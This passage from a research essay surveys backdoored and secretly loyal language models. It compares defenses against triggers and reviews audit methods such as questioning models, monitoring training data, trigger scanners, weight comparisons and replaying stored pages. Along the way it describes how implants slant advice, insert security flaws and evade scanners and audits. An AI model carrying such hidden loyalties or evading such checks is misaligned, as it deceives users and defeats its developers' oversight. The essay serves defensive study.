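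This policy works only if the model follows it. A backdoored model could ignore it, just as the models in Chen and colleagues' experiment ignored the user. If the payment software itself requires a person to click, the model can't complete the purchase alone.

Even then, the person needs enough information to spot the problem. A request to delete all backups should stand out, whether an instruction or a bare trigger caused it. But a request to buy kettle B looks normal, and the implanted model may have written the explanation beside it. People who approve dozens of requests a day may also stop reading them carefully.

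### Which defenses also stop a trigger

The table marks each answer as measured or reasoned. "Measured" means that researchers tested the defense on a backdoored model with a trigger present.

| Defense | Trigger beside an instruction | Trigger alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for instructions | Partly, if it recognizes the instruction (reasoned) | No (reasoned) |
| Simple labels on outside text | No (measured) | No (reasoned) |
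| Marking throughout or encoding | Might break a set phrase (reasoned) | Might break a set phrase (reasoned) |
| Reminders in the prompt | No, 100% compliance on the phishing task (measured) | No (reasoned) |
| StruQ | No, 96–100% compliance on the phishing task (measured) | No (reasoned) |
| SecAlign | Mostly no, about 98% compliance on the phishing task and 50% in one other case (measured) | No (reasoned) |
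| Separate reader and planner | Protects the choice of actions but not the information (reasoned) | Same (reasoned) |
| Limits on permissions and connections | Stop forbidden actions only (reasoned) | Same (reasoned) |
| Checking actions against the request | Should stop many unrelated actions (reasoned) | Same (reasoned) |
| Confirmation that the model must request | No, the model can skip it (reasoned) | No (reasoned) |
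| Confirmation that software enforces | Stops actions the user recognizes as wrong (reasoned) | Same (reasoned) |

The measured results all come from Chen and colleagues' three small models. The reasoning about permissions is still fairly secure because it depends on ordinary software, not on how a model responds to text. The reasoning about filters is less certain because a filter trained on many kinds of suspicious text might flag an odd phrase for reasons its developers didn't plan.

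### Harm that stays within the rules

Permission checks don't stop an agent from giving slanted advice, because giving advice is its job. A developer could require the kettle agent to quote a source for each measurement, which would make false numbers easier to catch, but the agent could still choose which true facts to emphasize.

Subtly bad code creates a similar problem. A coding agent must be able to edit files, and an edit that introduces a security flaw requires the same permission as one that fixes a bug. Isolating the agent limits what it can do while it works, but the harm comes later, when someone runs the finished program with much broader permissions. Tests may not catch the flaw, because they mostly check that the program does what its users want.

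Actions that are each permitted can also add up to a large loss. Suppose a company lets each of its customer service agents approve one refund of up to $50 a day without review. One faulty agent can lose at most $50 a day, which may seem acceptable if the company expects occasional, independent mistakes. But if 1,000 agents share an implant and read the same trigger, they could pay out $50,000 in a day without breaking any rule. A company-wide cap of $2,000 a day would limit the loss, but once reached, it would also delay genuine refunds until someone investigated.

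## Tests that look for the implant or its trigger

A spending cap limits what agents with an implant can do, but the implant stays in the model and can respond to the next planted page. Removing it requires finding it first. Researchers have tried questioning models, checking their training data and searching their weights for trigger phrases. These tests work best when the trigger is a fixed phrase and its effect is crude.

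### Questioning a loyal model

Lamerton and Roger audited the three versions of Qwen-2.5 they had made loyal to one politician, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. All the audits were black-box, meaning the auditor saw only what the model wrote.

Five techniques used prompts written in advance. The auditor asked the model directly about its loyalties, or wrote the opening words of either its answer or a supposedly private scratchpad. The auditor also prompted the model without its usual assistant format, or started a conversation and let the model write both sides. An automated auditing agent called Petri also held whole conversations with each model.

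Lamerton and Roger repeated this at five levels of auditor knowledge, from knowing only that hidden objectives exist to knowing everything about the loyalty. At each of the first four levels, every prewritten technique produced 30 answers per model.

| What the auditor knew | Detection with prewritten prompts | Petri conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No loyal behavior |
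| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No loyal behavior |
| The situation that activates the loyalty | 0% | No loyal behavior |
| The politician's name | 0–17%, about 5% on average | Scores close to those of the original models |
| Both the name and the situation | 18% for the 7-billion model | Loyal behavior in 40–50%, but also in 70% for the smallest original model |

At the first three levels, none of 1,350 answers revealed the loyalty. Auditors did slightly better when they knew the name, but not when they knew the activating situation. An auditor at the last level already knows both and is only confirming them.

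An audit can easily mislead without controls. Models often invent a loyalty when pressed about one. When the researchers read the 106 answers that an automated judge had flagged, they confirmed only 71. They also gave the 7-billion-parameter model the same prompts with four other politicians' names. It appeared loyal to those politicians in 4% to 8% of answers, which is the baseline for judging the 18% it showed for its real principal.

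The low detection rates are partly due to an unreliable implant. The models showed the loyal behavior less often with Petri than in the original tests, even when Petri was told exactly what to look for. An attacker with more resources could probably make the loyalty more reliable, which should also make it easier for a fully informed auditor to provoke.

### Checking the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success examining the training data. They mixed poisoned conversations into ordinary ones, drew 100 at random and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it would be as training data. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of the five top-rated conversations were poisoned, and at about 3%, one of three was. Models trained on these mixtures still acquired the loyalty, and auditing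 with prewritten prompts detected it in at most 3% of answers, even when the auditor knew the politician's name.

One poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation, so a monitor doesn't have to catch them all. But in each test, the monitor also gave its top rating to two clean conversations, about 2% of them. Suppose a million conversations include 250 poisoned ones, about the number of documents that were enough for a very simple backdoor. A monitor that caught 40% of the poisoned ones, as in the first test, would flag 100 of them along with about 20,000 clean ones.

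The poisoned conversations were also conspicuous because they showed an assistant encouraging extreme acts on a politician's behalf. Data that trains a model to mildly prefer kettle B would look much more innocent. Lamerton and Roger warn that some recent methods pass a trait to a model through data that appears unrelated to that trait. Someone who downloads an open-weight model also usually doesn't have its training data.

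### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that tries to recover the trigger (*The Trigger in the Haystack*). They assume the auditor has the model's files but doesn't know the trigger or what it does.

The scanner relies on three traits of backdoored models. First, a backdoored model tends to memorize its poisoned training examples, and it often writes some of them out, including the trigger, when given only the formatting marker that normally opens the user's turn. Second, when the trigger is present, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes more predictable. Third, incomplete versions of a trigger often work, so the scanner may need to recover only part of it.

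The scanner collects 510 outputs from the model, looks for fragments that recur in them and scores each fragment $x$ on a set of ordinary prompts $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

$L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model draws on the fragment while processing the prompt, $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how varied its output is, and $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely it is to still give its usual answer. All three should be low for a real trigger. The scanner keeps the ten fragments with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's behavior.

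Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. For backdoors that produce one fixed sentence, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%). For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, it found a working trigger in five of six models, although one of these triggers looked nothing like the original. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is consistent with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 21%.

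The scanner relies somewhat more on assumptions than this suggests. The researchers used different formula weights and different final checks for the two kinds of backdoor. One check tests whether a fragment makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions nearly identical, and the other tests whether it at least doubles the rate of insecure code. Neither check would catch a backdoor that changes only kettle recommendations. An auditor would need a third check, and would have to suspect slanted recommendations before thinking to write it.

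The scanner also places each fragment directly before the user's prompt, whereas a trigger on a web page reaches the model inside a tool result, often in the middle of a long task. A backdoor that responds only to triggers in tool results might stay dormant during the scan. So might one that also needs a particular tool, like the double-trigger backdoor in *Kerkoporta*.

Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed outputs, needs the model's files, and should be only one part of a defense. A company could scan its own closed model, but its customers couldn't. A scan of the weights also can't find a dormant rule in an agent's memory.

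### Triggers that are meanings

A backdoor that responds to a topic may have no recurring phrase for the scanner to extract. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a backdoor they had built and found only weak evidence of memorization.

Their own method looks for prompts close to a trigger. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean copy doesn't learn the hidden behavior. They then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts to see where the models' internal activity still differs.

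One of their backdoors activates when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter don't activate it, but the difference between the models on those prompts was still six standard deviations above normal, so an auditor who didn't know the trigger would know to investigate that topic. When the researchers trained the backdoored model to hide this difference, the backdoor became unreliable, activating in only 13% to 48% of the cases where it should have. They tried this training on only one backdoor.

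The method helps little with an arbitrary string, which has no neighborhood of related prompts. It therefore complements Microsoft's scanner, although both have been shown to work only on fairly small models. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known hidden behavior to the meaning that triggers it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A backdoor that also responds to inputs similar to its trigger is easier for an auditor to find, but this is a nuisance to the principal because the backdoor activates when it isn't meant to. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a backdoor on various ways of referring to Joe Biden. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, in up to 97% of tests. On the open web, a backdoor like that would activate on a large share of political news.

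### Searching for a phrase

Hughes and colleagues also tested a brute-force search for fixed triggers. They put the real trigger in a pool of about 24,000 random tokens, tried each one on about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the hidden behavior. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. But the search only works if the pool contains the trigger, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases. A high score also proves little if the model is easy to mislead. On one model, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger.

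An auditor who has the original version of a modified model can compare the two sets of weights. Khilar identified part of the trigger this way in 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, without running the suspect models. An auditor could use this test if someone published a backdoored version of an open-weight model, since the original is public. However, the test failed on all eight backdoored models that Khilar trained to avoid it, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

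Khilar tested backdoors added to a finished model, as did Bullwinkel and colleagues. An outsider who poisons public web text would more likely affect the earlier training on large collections of text. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests that backdoors learned at that stage may run through the model's normal machinery, so tests for abnormal activity could miss them.

### Testing a list of principals

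Auditors may be able to list the actors to whom someone would make a model secretly loyal, even though they can't list every possible trigger. Banerjee's list, described earlier, would have at most 2,000 names to test.

Lamerton and Roger's results give this some support, since the politician's name was the only single fact that helped their auditors. Their rates of 18% for the real principal and 4% to 8% for others also suggest how many answers a full sweep would need. If a loyal model shows signs of loyalty in 18% of answers about its principal and 6% of answers about anyone else, about 140 answers per name would catch the loyalty 90% of the time. On average, fewer than one of 2,000 other names would be wrongly flagged. Testing 2,000 names would take 280,000 answers, which an AI company could easily afford.

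The 18% comes from an auditor who also knew the activating situation. An auditor who didn't know it would have to try each name with each plausible situation, and 100 situations would raise the total to 28 million answers. Lamerton and Roger, who assume a more resource-intensive test with Petri, consider an exhaustive search impractical and suggest starting with the most likely combinations.

A model that stays neutral until it reads a password could pass all of these tests. Forethought describes password-activated loyalties as very hard for audits to catch. Against such a model, the tests are useful only after someone has caught it in its active state and wants to know whom it serves.

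The approach is more promising for the third kettle case, where the cue is ordinary news about the principal. An auditor who suspects the maker of kettle B can write a story about the company's poor year and see whether the model's advice changes. But Banerjee's list contains actors who might use AI to seize power, not kettle makers. Expanding it to include every company that would like better recommendations would add millions of entries.

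### Running a suspect model on stored pages

Anyone can save a copy of a public page that contains a trigger, so defenders can search for it in a way they can't with a private message. An auditor could run a suspect model and a trusted reference model on stored pages and look for pages that change only the suspect's behavior. The auditor wouldn't have to guess the trigger, since the stored pages would already contain it.

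Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took stored ChatGPT conversations and had OpenAI's candidate models write the next reply. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations and aimed to find any new kind of misbehavior that occurs in at least 0.003% of them. The models were much less likely to recognize a test than in ordinary evaluations, which matters if an implant stays inactive during tests. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to rerun an agent's recorded task with a different model, give it the same tool results and compare the conclusions at each step. These papers are the nearest published work, but neither tests for planted triggers, so what follows is reasoning and its numbers are illustrative.

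Suppose an AI company stores what its agents read and samples from that record. In the earlier examples, affected instances read 10 billion pages in a year, and the kettle page caused 34,200 activations. For a 95% chance of reproducing at least one activation, the auditor needs this many randomly chosen page reads:

$$n \approx \frac{3}{34{,}200 / 10{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 880{,}000$$

That is about 2.2 billion tokens for each model, which is feasible. The backup documentation, with 342 activations, would take 88 million reads. A wide broadcast is much easier to find this way than a narrow one. The test would also pick up false activations. At the earlier rate of one per million, about 3 million reads might expose the implant before the principal has planted anything.

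An outside auditor with only a web archive has a harder task, because the archive doesn't show which pages agents read. If the trigger were on 100 of the 1.2 billion pages that Khodayari and colleagues searched, the auditor would need to test a random sample of about 36 million pages. If it were on only one page, the auditor would have to test nearly the whole archive.

Recognizing an activation may be harder than producing one, because two models often disagree for reasons unrelated to the trigger. If they recommended different products after 5% of the 880,000 reads, the auditor would have 44,000 disagreements to examine, and the trigger would have caused about three of them. A deleted backup would stand out among these, but a recommendation for kettle B wouldn't. All three would come from the same page, which would help because the auditor could then test that page with many different requests.

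The auditor could also examine the model's internal activity. Matsuoka cites experiments in which simple probes of this activity detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave, without knowledge of the trigger. The probes ranked triggered cases above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time, but that doesn't establish a false alarm rate anywhere near one in a million.

The comparison also needs a reference model without the implant. For a modified open-weight model, the original is often suitable. For a company's own model, Forethought suggests training a smaller model to imitate it on data that doesn't contain the password, then checking whether the two diverge more when the password appears. This fails if the trigger is already common in the data, because the smaller model may learn the hidden behavior too.

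The rerun must also resemble the original session. Williams and colleagues predicted that one model would misuse its calculator tool in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, mostly because their test environment differed from the live product. A trigger that depends on the harness could go unnoticed for the same reason. The auditor would also have to restore the date, and an older archive wouldn't contain the recent headlines that activate some of the backdoors *SilentCall* (2026) mentions. A site that shows agents a special version of a page can keep the trigger out of public archives, though a record of what the agents received would still include it.

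Stored pages are most useful once somebody suspects a particular session. If the kettle agent read ten pages before making its strange recommendation, an investigator can rerun the session ten times, leaving out a different page each time. If removing one page restores the normal answer, the investigator can cut that page in half, see which half still has the effect, and repeat. About 12 rounds would narrow an average page of 2,500 tokens down to a word or two. The search would be harder if the trigger had two separate parts or the model responded only some of the time, but it would still cover one page instead of 125 trillion phrases.
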